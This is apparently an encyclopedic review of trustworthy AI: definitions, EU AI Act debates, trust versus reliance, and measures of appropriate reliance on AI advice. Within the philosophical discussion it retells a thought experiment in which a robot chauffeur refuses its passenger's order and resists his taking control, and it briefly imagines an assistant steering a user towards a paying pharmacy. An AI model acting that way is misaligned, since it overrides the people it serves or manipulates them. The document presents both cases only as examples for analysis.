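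One solution is to judge the chatbot separately as a translator, a programmer and so on. This works for common uses, but translating tax letters from Tigrinya has presumably contributed almost nothing to any chatbot's survival. Contracts suit such cases better, since a supplier or the charity can say which tasks it vouches for, although users then have no assurance about the rest. Certification has the same difficulty, because an inspector cannot test uses that nobody has thought of yet. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the certification of general-purpose AI as an emerging challenge.

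Kelp and Simion also discuss a rival proposal, which derives a system's obligations from the norms that should govern its role in a social practice. On this view, any system the volunteers used to translate letters would owe clients some of what a human interpreter owes them, such as confidentiality. They object that factory machines would then be subject to moral norms just because they took over human work. The objection seems stronger for a machine that welds car doors than for a chatbot that reads people's tax letters.

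### European, American and international definitions

Public bodies have mostly defined trustworthy AI by listing properties. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published ethics guidelines with seven requirements. In January 2023 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the first version of its AI Risk Management Framework, which lists its own characteristics. Both documents are voluntary. The table pairs each European requirement with the nearest item in the NIST list.

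| European requirement | Nearest NIST characteristic | A question about the charity's translator |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None of its own | Can a volunteer correct a translation? |
| Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient | Does it get deadlines right, even in a badly scanned letter? |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | What happens to the letters afterwards? |
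| Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Do clients know that a machine did the translation? |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Is it as good in Tigrinya as in Spanish? |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None of its own | How much energy does it use? |
| Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Who compensates a client for a fine? |

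NIST discusses human oversight and effects on society, but not as separate characteristics. It treats validity and reliability as a foundation for the other characteristics, whereas the European guidelines give all seven requirements equal importance.

ISO/IEC 22989, the 2022 international standard on AI terminology, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a way that someone can verify. The definition itself prescribes no particular properties, so what makes a system trustworthy depends on who is affected and what they expect. It is stricter than Jacovi and colleagues' definition in one respect, because it excludes capable systems whose capability nobody can check.

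"Expectations" is ambiguous. If clients have learned to expect mistakes from machine translation, a system that translates poorly meets their expectations. The definition makes more sense if the expectations are normative, as in Buechner and Tavani's model, but then somebody has to decide what clients are entitled to expect.

Simion and Kelp object that lists don't explain why a property belongs on them. Without that explanation, nobody can tell whether a list describes trustworthiness in general or only typical examples of it. Energy use, for example, matters for the climate, but a client who needs the right deadline can't use it to decide whether to depend on the translator. Energy use bears on trustworthiness in Hawley's sense only if someone has made a commitment about it. The European list seems to describe responsible AI, of which trustworthiness is one part.

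Jacovi and colleagues see the list more favourably, as a source of useful contracts. On this reading, the list is a guide to what users may want developers to promise, and it does not have to define trustworthiness.

### When requirements conflict

Lukyanenko and colleagues had already complained that guidelines conflict, and the requirements within these lists can conflict too. Suppose the translator gets 80% of deadlines right in Tigrinya, and the supplier could raise this to 90% by keeping clients' letters and training on them. The supplier would then have a record of people's debts on its servers. The European list includes both accuracy and privacy, but no rule for weighing one against the other.

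Measures of a single requirement can also conflict. Jacovi and colleagues point out that fairness has several formal measures, each covering only part of what people mean by it, and that no system can satisfy them all. Suppose the translator also flags urgent letters, and 40 of every 100 letters in Polish are urgent but only 20 of every 100 in Spanish. A system that makes no errors has equal error rates in both languages, but it flags Polish letters at twice the rate. To flag 30 of every 100 in each language, it would have to miss at least 10 urgent Polish letters and wrongly flag at least 10 Spanish ones.

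The European guidelines and NIST both recognize this problem. The guidelines treat acknowledging and evaluating trade-offs as part of accountability, and NIST says that the right balance depends on the setting. This advice is reasonable, but two careful developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the letters.

Simion and Kelp can go further in some cases, because on their view a system needs a property only if its function requires it. They think a credit-scoring system probably has to be explainable, since rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A cancer-diagnosis system need not be very explainable to patients, who would understand little of the explanation, so accuracy should usually take priority if the two conflict. The charity's dilemma is harder to resolve this way, because a translator's function clearly requires accuracy, but privacy matters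 for reasons that have little to do with translating.

Separate contracts do not resolve it either, though they do disclose the choice. The supplier can say that it keeps letters written in Tigrinya and deletes the others, and a client who wants her debts kept private can ask for a human translator.

### Trustworthiness and acceptable risk

The European Union brought the idea of trustworthy AI from the guidelines into law with the AI Act, adopted in 2024. Smuha and Morandini, writing about the proposal, called the move from ethics guidelines to a legal framework an important milestone. One of the Act's purposes, stated in Article 1, is to promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The Act sorts AI systems by risk. Providers of high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring, must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and reach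 a suitable level of accuracy. They must also judge that any remaining risk is acceptable. Most of these duties do not yet apply in late 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, argued that the EU confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They reviewed research on institutional trust and on AI in the public sector, and concluded that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and overstates what its law can do. In a 2022 preprint of the article, they warned that people's trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use.

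Credit scoring shows why the two ideas differ. A regulator might accept a system that wrongly rejects one good applicant in fifty because the system makes loans cheaper for everyone else. An applicant could agree that this risk is acceptable for society and still have good reason not to trust the system with her own application, for instance if most of the errors affect self-employed people like her. Whether a risk is acceptable depends on both its size and the benefits of taking it, which may go to other people.

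It also matters who judges trustworthiness. According to The Regulatory Review's *Is the Artificial Intelligence Act Trustworthy?* (2023), Laux and colleagues criticised the proposed Act for leaving risk assessment to AI developers, who would in effect decide whether their own systems were trustworthy. They recommended a more participatory approach. The final Act still lets providers assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

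One reply is that lawmakers have to set a threshold and cannot consider each person's reasons for trusting each system. Acceptable risk would then be a minimum, and people could demand more before they trusted a system. *Beyond Trustworthy AI* observes that the Act contains no explicit policy goal concerning human trust, which suggests another reply. If the EU only wanted safer systems, it has not failed just because people remain wary of them. This answers the charge that the Act won't create trust, but makes the charge of overselling harder to answer, since lawmakers could have called the systems "acceptably safe" instead of "trustworthy".

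Some critics want the law to address trust more directly. *The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act and trust* argues that trust in healthcare also depends on personal contact and on what people think a system's makers intend, and proposes a Bill of Rights for AI with measures to build trust. Such measures could backfire if they made people trust systems more without making the systems better. Participation is less risky when it changes the system as well as people's opinion of it. For example, if self-employed applicants had a say in how a credit-scoring system was tested, they could ask for its error rate among self-employed people, and the provider would have to reduce a high rate or justify it.

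## Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers who study trust think people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a chair, but can trust only other people and perhaps organisations. They therefore think the European guidelines and the AI Act are mistaken to call AI systems trustworthy, since this assumes that people can trust them. Some add that talk of trusting machines draws attention away from the companies that make them.

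Suppose Ruth, who has epilepsy, must take a tablet at eight every evening. She could set an alarm clock, ask her brother to ring her, or ask the AI assistant on her phone, which replies, "I promise I'll remind you." Whichever she chooses, she may miss the tablet and have a seizure if no reminder comes. The dispute is whether the assistant's failure would be like the clock's or like her brother's.

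### Betrayal and disappointment

The usual test for distinguishing trust from reliance comes from Annette Baier's 1986 essay "Trust and Antitrust". Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, explains it with a teacher who notices that a colleague passes his door at five to twelve every day and starts using this as his signal to go to class. If the colleague stays away one day, the teacher may be disappointed but has no reason to complain. If the colleague had promised to knock and forgot, the teacher would feel betrayed. For Baier, the possibility of betrayal is a sign of trust, and people can at most rely on objects.

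Philosophers differ on why betrayal makes sense in one case and not in the other. Baier thought that the trustor counts on the trustee's goodwill. Richard Holton tied trust to a stance that people take towards persons and not towards things. His main example was the trust fall, in which someone decides to trust others before knowing whether they will catch her, and falls backwards into their arms. Karen Jones argued in 1996 that the trustor is optimistic about the trustee's goodwill and competence, and expects the trustee to be moved to act by the thought that she is counting on them. In 2012 she wrote that a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act. Ruth's brother, for example, rings partly because he knows she is waiting for the call. Hawley's account requires only that he has a commitment to ring.

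The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jones as writing, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." By "artificial" she may have meant organisations, since she had just mentioned firms and government bodies. Still, by her rule, Ruth's assistant can be trusted only if it is an agent with a will, and being software does not settle whether it is.

### The sceptical argument

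Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense ‘Trustworthy AI’*, traces the objection to trustworthy AI back to this earlier philosophy, and to its premise that trust entails a human trustee. The fullest version comes from Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, who looks for five things in trust between people. The trustor has confidence that the trustee will do something, believes the trustee competent to do it, is vulnerable if it goes undone, may feel betrayed in that case, and thinks the trustee has the right kind of motive. AI can satisfy the first three. The argument that it fails the other two runs roughly as follows:

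1. To trust someone is to expect them to act out of goodwill, or out of a commitment for which others can hold them responsible.
2. An AI system feels nothing, so it has no goodwill.
3. An AI system is not morally responsible for what it does.
4. So people can rely on an AI system, but it is not the kind of thing they can trust.
5. Only something of that kind can be worthy of trust, so no AI system is trustworthy.

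The first premise excludes what Ryan calls the rational account, on which trusting someone is just predicting that they will do what we rely on them to do. He borrows Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him while the sanctions last. If they know his reasons, they don't trust him, so he can disappoint them but not betray them. Ryan concludes that the rational account describes reliance. If he is right, Taddeo's e-trust is reliance too, because her artificial agents choose one another by their records and have no psychological attitudes.

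Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, also argues from two cases that AI can be relied on but not trusted. A thief relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday, and a man in chronic pain relies on the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. Only the patient trusts the person he relies on. Hatherley compares AI to the sun, which people confidently rely on to rise but do not really trust.

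The thief shows that people can rely on someone without trusting them, but he is a poor model for someone who uses medical AI, because the homeowner doesn't know that he is relying on her and never invited him to. The sun is a poor comparison too, since nobody designed it to help anyone, whereas companies build diagnostic systems for patients and encourage hospitals to use them. Ruth's alarm clock is a better comparison for the sceptics, because somebody designed it to help her and most people would still say that it cannot betray her.

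Goodwill is a less secure part of the argument than responsibility. Onora O'Neill pointed out that a patient may trust a doctor's professionalism without expecting goodwill, and according to Nguyen most theorists have since given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill. On responsibility, Hatherley argues that if an AI system missed a disease and the patient died, it would be misguided to blame the system. People would hold its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital responsible. This is hard to dispute for the systems Hatherley had in mind, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what machines feel.

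Ryan doesn't deny that people trust machines, but he calls this "misplaced trust", O'Neill's term. Misplaced trust is still trust, so his conclusion is easier to defend if it means that trusting an AI system is always a mistake, rather than that it never happens. Tallant argues in *You can trust the ladder, but you shouldn't* that people do trust inanimate objects, such as a ladder to hold their weight, and that this challenges the orthodox view. The "you shouldn't" in his title is close to Ryan's position.

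### "Conceptual nonsense"

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote the European guidelines, called trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" in a 2019 newspaper article. He argued that the phrase is a category mistake because it applies to machines a word that makes sense only for people. He also described the guidelines as ethics-washing, which means making an industry look responsible without binding it to anything. Everett and colleagues quote his description of the guidelines as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". The two charges are independent, since a guideline could be decoration even if machines could be trusted, and a law about "reliable AI" could be strict or empty.

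Ryan and Hatherley both want to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI", but reliability covers only some of the requirements on the European list. Ruth's assistant could remind her every evening without fail while its maker sold the fact that she has epilepsy to an insurer. Calling the assistant untrustworthy would at least suggest that something is wrong. For a similar reason, *Keep Trusting* proposes keeping the notion of trustworthy AI for the ethically relevant aspects of how people design and use these systems. Ryan could answer that the company did wrong, so we should call the company untrustworthy rather than the assistant.

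### Who answers for a failure

The sceptics' practical worry is about blame. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what a learning machine does, because nobody controls it well enough. Ryan thinks this conclusion is too convenient for the industry. If faulty software made a self-driving car crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to reply that the car makes its own decisions. Calling the car trustworthy, he argues, treats it as someone who can take the blame and so excuses its makers. Deroy also worries that the language of trust encourages people to treat AI as having human-like capacities when it is a tool.

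Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people in a simulated drone-strike task felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. In simulated flight tasks, people who received automated recommendations missed more events and took more wrong actions than people who received none. Everett and colleagues suggest that these people may have felt less accountable. The experiments show that assistance can weaken a person's sense of responsibility, but because they only compared having help with not having it, they don't show whether using the word "trust" has any further effect. Using the word doesn't always shift responsibility away from manufacturers, since people call brakes trustworthy and still sue the manufacturer when they fail.

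Restricting the word "trust" to agents also has a drawback. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, finds some prominent arguments against extending trust to non-agents indecisive, and points out that if only agents can be trusted, it is also harder to *distrust* anything else. If Ruth suspects that her assistant steers her towards a pharmacy that pays for the traffic, "unreliable" doesn't express her suspicion, because the assistant may steer her there very reliably. A sceptic would tell her to distrust the company, which is good advice if she can find out which of the several companies involved is responsible.

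### Trust as not questioning

Nguyen rejects the first premise. He accepts that one form of trust concerns other people's motives, but argues for a second form, which he calls the unquestioning attitude. A person has it when she relies on something to do its job and has put aside the question of whether it will. At one level, Ruth is disposed to accept at once that the reminder will come, and at a second level, she is disposed to dismiss doubts about it. Strong evidence can still change her mind, but she doesn't consider ordinary small doubts. She needs some attitudes like this because nobody has time to keep checking everything they depend on.

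Trust differs from reliance, since people can rely on something without trusting it. A novice climber halfway up a wall depends on the rope for her life but can't stop worrying about it, while an experienced climber concentrates on the climb without thinking about the rope. Nguyen was hit head-on by a driver who had lost control. Afterwards he relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their goodwill, but he could no longer take them for granted. A theory of trust based only on beliefs about motives would not explain this change.

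He also tries to meet Baier's test, the more ambitious part of his case. He quotes a woman who lived through an earthquake and called being betrayed by the ground "the ultimate treachery". He argues that people use trust to make outside things part of their own thinking and acting, so when such a thing fails, they feel betrayed much as they do by shaking hands or a failing memory. If Ruth has left it to the assistant to remember her tablets, the assistant has become something like a part of her memory.

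One may doubt that this is betrayal. Someone whose memory fails is frightened and perhaps angry, but she doesn't think her memory owed her anything and chose not to deliver. Nguyen grants that the two kinds of betrayal differ and that objects are not open to moral criticism. He doesn't think the language is metaphorical, but says that even if it is, there is a relationship stronger than mere reliance that needs explaining. That seems right, and the example of the climbers is enough to show it without the earthquake.

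Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò propose a related account of trust, which has layers. In the lowest, simple trust, a person relies on something without monitoring it. Ruth trusts her assistant in this sense if she doesn't also set the clock. This account also rejects the first premise, at least for simple trust. It can disagree with Nguyen's account, because his condition is about Ruth's state of mind. If she doesn't set the clock but frets about it all evening, she has simple trust in the assistant but doesn't trust it in Nguyen's sense, because she hasn't stopped questioning.

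Coliva (2025) goes further in *Hinge trust*. Drawing on Wittgenstein, she takes trust to be a primitive stance towards people, objects, our senses and our surroundings, which comes before the ability to form justified beliefs. On this view, it is a mistake to start with reliance and ask whether trust also requires goodwill or a commitment. This would undermine the first premise, but it describes something so basic that it offers little guidance about a particular phone assistant.

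None of these accounts implies that unquestioning trust in a machine is wise. The Prindle Institute, introducing an interview with Nguyen, warns that such trust leaves people at the mercy of large corporations without their noticing how vulnerable they have become, and Ryan would fully agree.

### Machines that seem like someone

Mark Coeckelbergh accepts that artefacts fail the strict criteria for trust, but argues that they can still contribute to what he calls "virtual trust" or "quasi trust" when they appear to people as social others. On his relational view, as Ryan reports it, trust depends on how the machine appears to the trustor, not on whether it really has the capacities that strict accounts demand. He therefore rejects the inference that people cannot trust a machine because it lacks those capacities. Ryan replies that quasi trust is misplaced trust and can deceive people about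 what AI can do.

There is good evidence that machines appear this way to many people. Everett and colleagues review findings that people apply social rules to computers and see personalities in them, along with a preprint suggesting that people think AI can have good intentions. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, note that users have come to credit language models with emotions and consciousness, often against expert opinion, and that this may affect trust. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports experiments in which describing a model as a companion changed the mental capacities people ascribed to it. So a company can encourage quasi trust through its advertising without improving the product.

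A survey about whether "I trust the AI" sounds natural doesn't answer the narrower question of whether people feel betrayed by a machine or merely let down. In the best-known case in the philosophical literature, Herman Tavani imagines being in a car driven by a robot chauffeur, Johnny-Bot, with his wife in urgent need of a hospital. He orders the robot to drive through a red light. It refuses, and resists when he tries to take the controls. Tavani says that he would feel let down, but that it would be unfair to call this betrayal, because the robot's program left it no freedom to do anything else.

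Ryan takes this as support for the sceptical view. It supports the claim that feeling betrayed would be the wrong reaction, but it can't show how people would actually react. A husband with a dying wife might not think about the robot's lack of freedom.

The test may also be too strict. Stout (2022), in *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty*, argues that betrayal is only one kind of breach of trust. If Ruth's brother falls asleep after a double shift and doesn't ring, he has failed her trust, but "betrayed" seems much too harsh. So even if a machine can't betray anyone, it takes a further argument to show that nobody can trust one. Holton, too, later emphasized betrayal less than he had at first.

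People can even trust a system because it has no motives. Boyd (2024) suggests that people who believe conspiracy theories, and so tend to think that others are trying to mislead them, may trust a chatbot because it seems neutral. He adds that a chatbot is only as neutral as the material it draws on. The first premise rules out this kind of trust, since these users want a source with no intentions towards them.

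### The people behind the machine

Another response is that when people say they trust an AI system, they mean that they trust its makers. Sanford Goldberg argues that we can hold designers to account when their artefacts fail, which would explain why someone feels betrayed when a phone breaks. This response disputes none of the sceptical argument's premises. It denies only that ordinary talk of trusting AI is confused, because on this reading such talk is about the makers rather than the machine.

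Ryan accepts that people can trust companies and their employees. Buechner and Tavani claim that people can also trust a network of humans and programs, such as eBay. Ryan responds that users trust eBay to protect them from fraud but only rely on its algorithms. In Buechner and Tavani's own example, a passenger may resent an airline for bad service without resenting any employee. Ryan argues from this that trust in a whole doesn't have to extend to its parts, whether those are people or software.

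Nguyen has two objections to putting all the trust in the makers. The first is that makers no longer understand some of their systems, such as machine-learning algorithms whose workings nobody can follow. This objection is weak, because a drug company is answerable for side effects it can't explain. His second objection is better. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, and she can't learn this from the manufacturer's good intentions. Ruth could likewise be fully confident in the company and still doubt an assistant that has been erratic since she changed phones.

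So it makes sense to feel betrayed by the makers over some failures but not others. If the company dropped evening reminders to save money and told nobody, Ruth can reasonably feel betrayed by it. If the company was careful and its product failed because of a fault that no reasonable test would have caught, there may be nobody for her to feel betrayed by, and disappointment is probably the only response that fits.

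### Models that make promises

Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, and set general AI aside as speculative. He also described a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed. An assistant that can discuss almost anything and produces the words "I promise" fits that description less well, because language models learn how to reply and nobody wrote this promise in advance. This doesn't show that the assistant feels anything or has committed itself to keeping the promise.

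A talking doll that says "I'll always be here" has promised nothing, because words alone don't create a commitment. Unlike the doll, the assistant can store the time, move the reminder when Ruth says she is flying to New York, and explain afterwards why it failed. It might even meet the requirement in Jones's 2012 description and treat being counted on as a reason to act. One could test this by telling it in half the trials that a missed tablet could cause a seizure, and seeing whether it then sets a second alert. If it did, its behaviour would depend on Ruth's reliance in the right way. Jones's earlier account, which Ryan uses, is stricter because the trustee has to be *moved*, and Ryan takes that to require feeling. Philosophers who define trust by responsiveness therefore have to decide whether acting on a reason is enough.

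Responsibility is a harder obstacle. When Ruth's brother breaks his promise, he may feel ashamed and he has a relationship to lose, and she can reproach him. The assistant can produce an apology, but it can't compensate her, and by the next conversation it may have no record of what happened. Its promise makes Ryan's worry about blame more pressing, because Ruth has an assurance but it is unclear who gave it. The obvious remedy is to treat the assistant's promises as the company's, which would give Ruth a trustee who can be held to them.

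### What would settle the dispute

The table shows which reminders Ruth could trust under each account.

| Account | Alarm clock | AI assistant | Brother |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and Hatherley | No, only rely on it | No, only rely on it | Yes |
| Nguyen's second form of trust | If she has stopped questioning it | If she has stopped questioning it | If she has stopped questioning him |
| Ferrario, Loi and Viganò's simple trust | If she relies on it unmonitored | If she relies on it unmonitored | If she relies on him unmonitored |
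| Coeckelbergh's quasi trust | Hardly, as it doesn't seem like anyone | If it seems like someone to her | Yes, and fully |
| Trust in the makers | Only the manufacturer | Only the company | Yes |

The disagreement between the sceptics and Ferrario, Loi and Viganò is mostly about the word "trust". Both sides can agree that Ruth doesn't monitor the assistant and that it wishes her neither well nor ill. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò call this simple trust and the sceptics call it reliance, and no discovery about Ruth or the assistant would show that either side was wrong. Each side need only say which sense of "trust" it means. The sceptics do need a term for relying on a system one no longer checks, because this carries different risks from relying on a system one still checks.

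The disagreement with Nguyen is partly about facts. Researchers could let the same reminder fail for people who had stopped questioning it and for people who still had doubts, then compare their reactions. If the first group was only more surprised, his talk of betrayal would look like a figure of speech. If they also felt wronged, the experiment still couldn't show whether that feeling was justified.

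Coeckelbergh and Ryan disagree about values. They could agree on what the assistant is and how it appears to Ruth, and still disagree about whether it is acceptable for her to treat it as someone. Evidence that people make worse decisions when they treat an assistant as someone would count against quasi trust, but it would not settle the question for anyone who thinks the illusion is wrong even when it is harmless.

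Whether a machine could have goodwill depends on whether goodwill requires feeling and whether a machine could feel anything. Responsibility is partly up to us, because societies decide whom to blame and who has to pay, but making an AI system legally liable for damages would not by itself make it appropriate to resent the system. The claim that the word "trustworthy" protects companies is the easiest to test. Researchers could give people the same report of Ruth's seizure, with the assistant described as "trustworthy" in one version and "reliable" in the other, and ask who should compensate her.

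## How appropriate reliance is measured

Researchers can watch what Ruth does with her assistant's advice, whether she trusts the assistant or only relies on it. Finding out whether she was right to take the advice is harder. Researchers can ask people about their trust or observe their behaviour, but they also need a standard for judging whether that behaviour is appropriate.

### Asking people and watching them

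Michaela Benk and her colleagues collected 1,156 empirical articles from 2000 to 2023 for *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*. They included studies whose authors said they were measuring trust, whether the data concerned attitudes, beliefs, intentions or behaviour. They left out studies of "reliance". Two experiments could therefore measure the same thing, such as how many recommendations people accepted, but only the one described as measuring trust would be included.

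Benk (2024) summarises an earlier version of the review in *Two Decades of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*. She reports that most of the articles her team read closely did not develop a theoretical model or hypothesis about trust. She suggests that measuring behaviour, such as reliance, may give more robust results than asking people how they feel.

Questionnaires and behavioural measures of reliance agree only moderately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's questionnaire answers about relying on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. The answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in this behaviour (0.425 squared) and only 7% of the variation in how often people used the system's explanations.

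Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, found an apparently weaker link between trust and behaviour. Their 199 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI system, and then answered four questions about their trust in it. People with more trust were more likely to take correct advice and less likely to resist incorrect advice, but the standardised coefficients were only 0.06 and −0.05. About half of the participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. When their own first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, this group switched to the AI's answer 39% of the time, compared with 30% for the others. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 and 4.45 out of 7. The difference in switching was only just statistically significant, but a researcher using only the questionnaire would have missed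 it.

One possible reason is that questionnaires usually measure attitudes to a system in general, while people decide case by case whether to rely on it. This fits the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, in which the warning reliably affected only the ratings of individual cases. But the correlations between those ratings, of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, ranged from 0.87 to 0.93, so participants hardly distinguished between them. The study also did not record reliance behaviour to compare with the ratings.

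Questionnaires are still useful, although they are a poor substitute for counting accepted recommendations when the question is how people use advice. Some questionnaires score distrust separately from trust, which such a count cannot do. A modest correlation between trust scores and reliance is unsurprising, because trust is only one cause of reliance in Lee and See's model.

### Counting what people do with advice

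Suppose Ines, a tree surveyor, judges from photographs whether each of 100 ash trees has a fungal disease. She gives a first answer, sees an AI system's yes or no, and answers again. Laboratory tests show that her first answer was right for 60 trees and the AI's for 80. Both were right on 50 trees, only Ines on 10, only the AI on 30, and neither on 10.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two simple measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. If Ines and the AI initially disagree about 40 of 100 trees and she switches to its answer for 21 of them, her switch fraction is 52.5%. Her agreement fraction is 81%, but it would have been 60% without the advice because their answers already matched for the other 60 trees.

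For numerical estimates, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes "weight of advice", which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the AI's. Someone who guesses that a tree is 20 metres tall, sees an AI estimate of 30 and settles on 25 has given the advice a weight of one half.

These measures don't show whether Ines was right to switch. To find that out, researchers sort the disagreements by who was right. The table uses Schemmer and colleagues' names for the four outcomes and adds how often each happens to Ines.

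| Who was right at first | She switches to the AI's answer | She keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI (30 trees) | Correct AI reliance: 18 | Under-reliance: 12 |
| Only Ines (10 trees) | Over-reliance: 3 | Correct self-reliance: 7 |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the 60 trees on which Ines and the AI agreed. If she keeps the shared answer, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself, and if she changes it, she is relying on neither.

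Researchers use different names for the same outcomes. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares several schemes, one of which uses "beneficial over-reliance" for what Schemmer and colleagues call "correct AI reliance". Readers who compare rates of over-reliance across studies therefore have to check what each study counted as over-reliance.

### Two ratios and a label

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four outcomes into two ratios, each between 0 and 1:

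- Relative AI reliance is the number of correct switches divided by the number of cases in which the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. For Ines it is 18/30, or 0.6.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of times the person rightly held firm divided by the number of cases in which she was right at first and the AI was wrong. For Ines it is 7/10, or 0.7.

Calculating the ratios requires her first answers. Many earlier studies counted only how often people ended up following correct advice. By that measure Ines scores 85%, because she ends up with the AI's answer for 68 of the 80 trees it got right. But she had already judged 50 of those trees correctly by herself.

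Now suppose her colleague Tom gives the same first answers and then always follows the AI.

| | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Trees right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.6 | 0.7 | 75 |
| Tom | 1 | 0 | 80 |
| Best possible | 1 | 1 | 90 |

The best possible score is 90 because no choice between the two answers can rescue the 10 trees that both got wrong.

Ines seems the more discerning of the two, and her ratios have a higher average (0.65 against 0.5), but she gets five fewer trees right. The average gives both ratios equal weight, although the kinds of case they measure are not equally common. Here, raising relative AI reliance by 0.1 means three more trees right, while raising relative self-reliance by the same amount means only one more.

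So whose reliance is appropriate? Schemmer and colleagues reserve the word for people who, with advice, do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Ines fails because 75 is less than 80, and Tom fails because he only equals the AI. To beat the AI, a person has to gain more by rightly holding firm than she loses by rejecting good advice:

RSR × IA > (1 − RAIR) × CA

RSR is relative self-reliance, RAIR is relative AI reliance, IA is the number of cases in which only the person was right at first, and CA is the number in which only the AI was right. For Ines, the left side is 7 and the right side is 12. She would need to switch to the AI's answer for 24 of the 30 trees instead of 18, which would give her 81 correct answers. The formula compares her result only with the AI's, so a person who does better than the AI without advice would also have to check that the advice had not lowered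 her own score.

The label can change with the mix of trees, even if the ratios and how well Ines uses advice stay the same. Suppose she and the AI had each been the only one right about 20 trees, so that both scored 70 alone. With the same ratios of 0.6 and 0.7, she would finish with 50 + 12 + 14 = 76 trees right, and her reliance would be appropriate.

Tom's case is also awkward, because he over-relies on the AI each time he follows its wrong advice on the ten trees he had been right about. But if nothing in the photographs shows when the AI is wrong, following it every time is the best he can do. Schemmer and colleagues accept this for random errors, and intend their measure for tasks in which people could learn to recognise at least some of the errors. It therefore seems better to report both ratios, the number of cases behind each, and the final score than to report only whether reliance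 was "appropriate".

A single score for appropriate reliance can also mislead, because if an AI system is usually right, people can raise the score just by following it more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the advice raised the score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had about the same effect on whether people followed the advice when it was right as when it was wrong, so the gain is not evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

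Two ratios, relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, would show whether people are following both correct and incorrect advice more often, because doing so raises the first and lowers the second. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern with example-based explanations, which raised relative AI reliance compared with another style of explanation and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

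Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that asking participants for a first answer has drawbacks. People who have already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which could explain why the study's participants took up so little correct advice. In many real jobs, the advice is also on the screen from the start. Schemmer and colleagues suggest that researchers could instead train a model on decisions people made without advice, and use it to estimate what each participant would have answered first.

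### The wrong rate or the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance can contradict itself. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they seem to be relying on it too little. But in several studies with this result, most of the loss came from people accepting wrong advice, which counts as relying on it too much.

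To solve this, they separate how often a person follows the AI from which cases she follows it in. They define the reliance level as the probability that she chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own, which is 21/40 for Ines. They compare this level with that of a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the same photographs and the same two answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the better one. A person over-relies if her reliance level is higher than this decision-maker's and under-relies if it is lower, so both terms now describe a rate instead of single decisions.

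The method uses four scores:

- The baseline is the better of the person alone and the AI alone, which here is the AI's 80.
- The benchmark is what the rational decision-maker would score.
- The third score is what the rational decision-maker would get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as Ines does.
- The last is what Ines actually scored, 75.

The gap between the benchmark and the third score is what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, which comes from Ines relying on the AI at the wrong rate. The gap between the third score and her own is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI for the wrong trees. Lee and See draw a similar distinction between calibration and resolution, but they apply it to trust instead of behaviour.

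The size of the losses depends on what a surveyor can tell from the photographs. At one extreme, a rational surveyor could foresee every error. In a more realistic version, she can see only whether a photograph is sharp. Suppose 30 of the disagreements are about sharp photographs, and the AI is right on 27 of them. Another 10 are about blurred photographs, and the AI is right on 3. She would follow the AI on the sharp photographs and Ines's first answers on the blurred ones, and score 50 + 27 + 7 = 84.

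| | Every error foreseeable | Only sharpness helps |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 90 | 84 |
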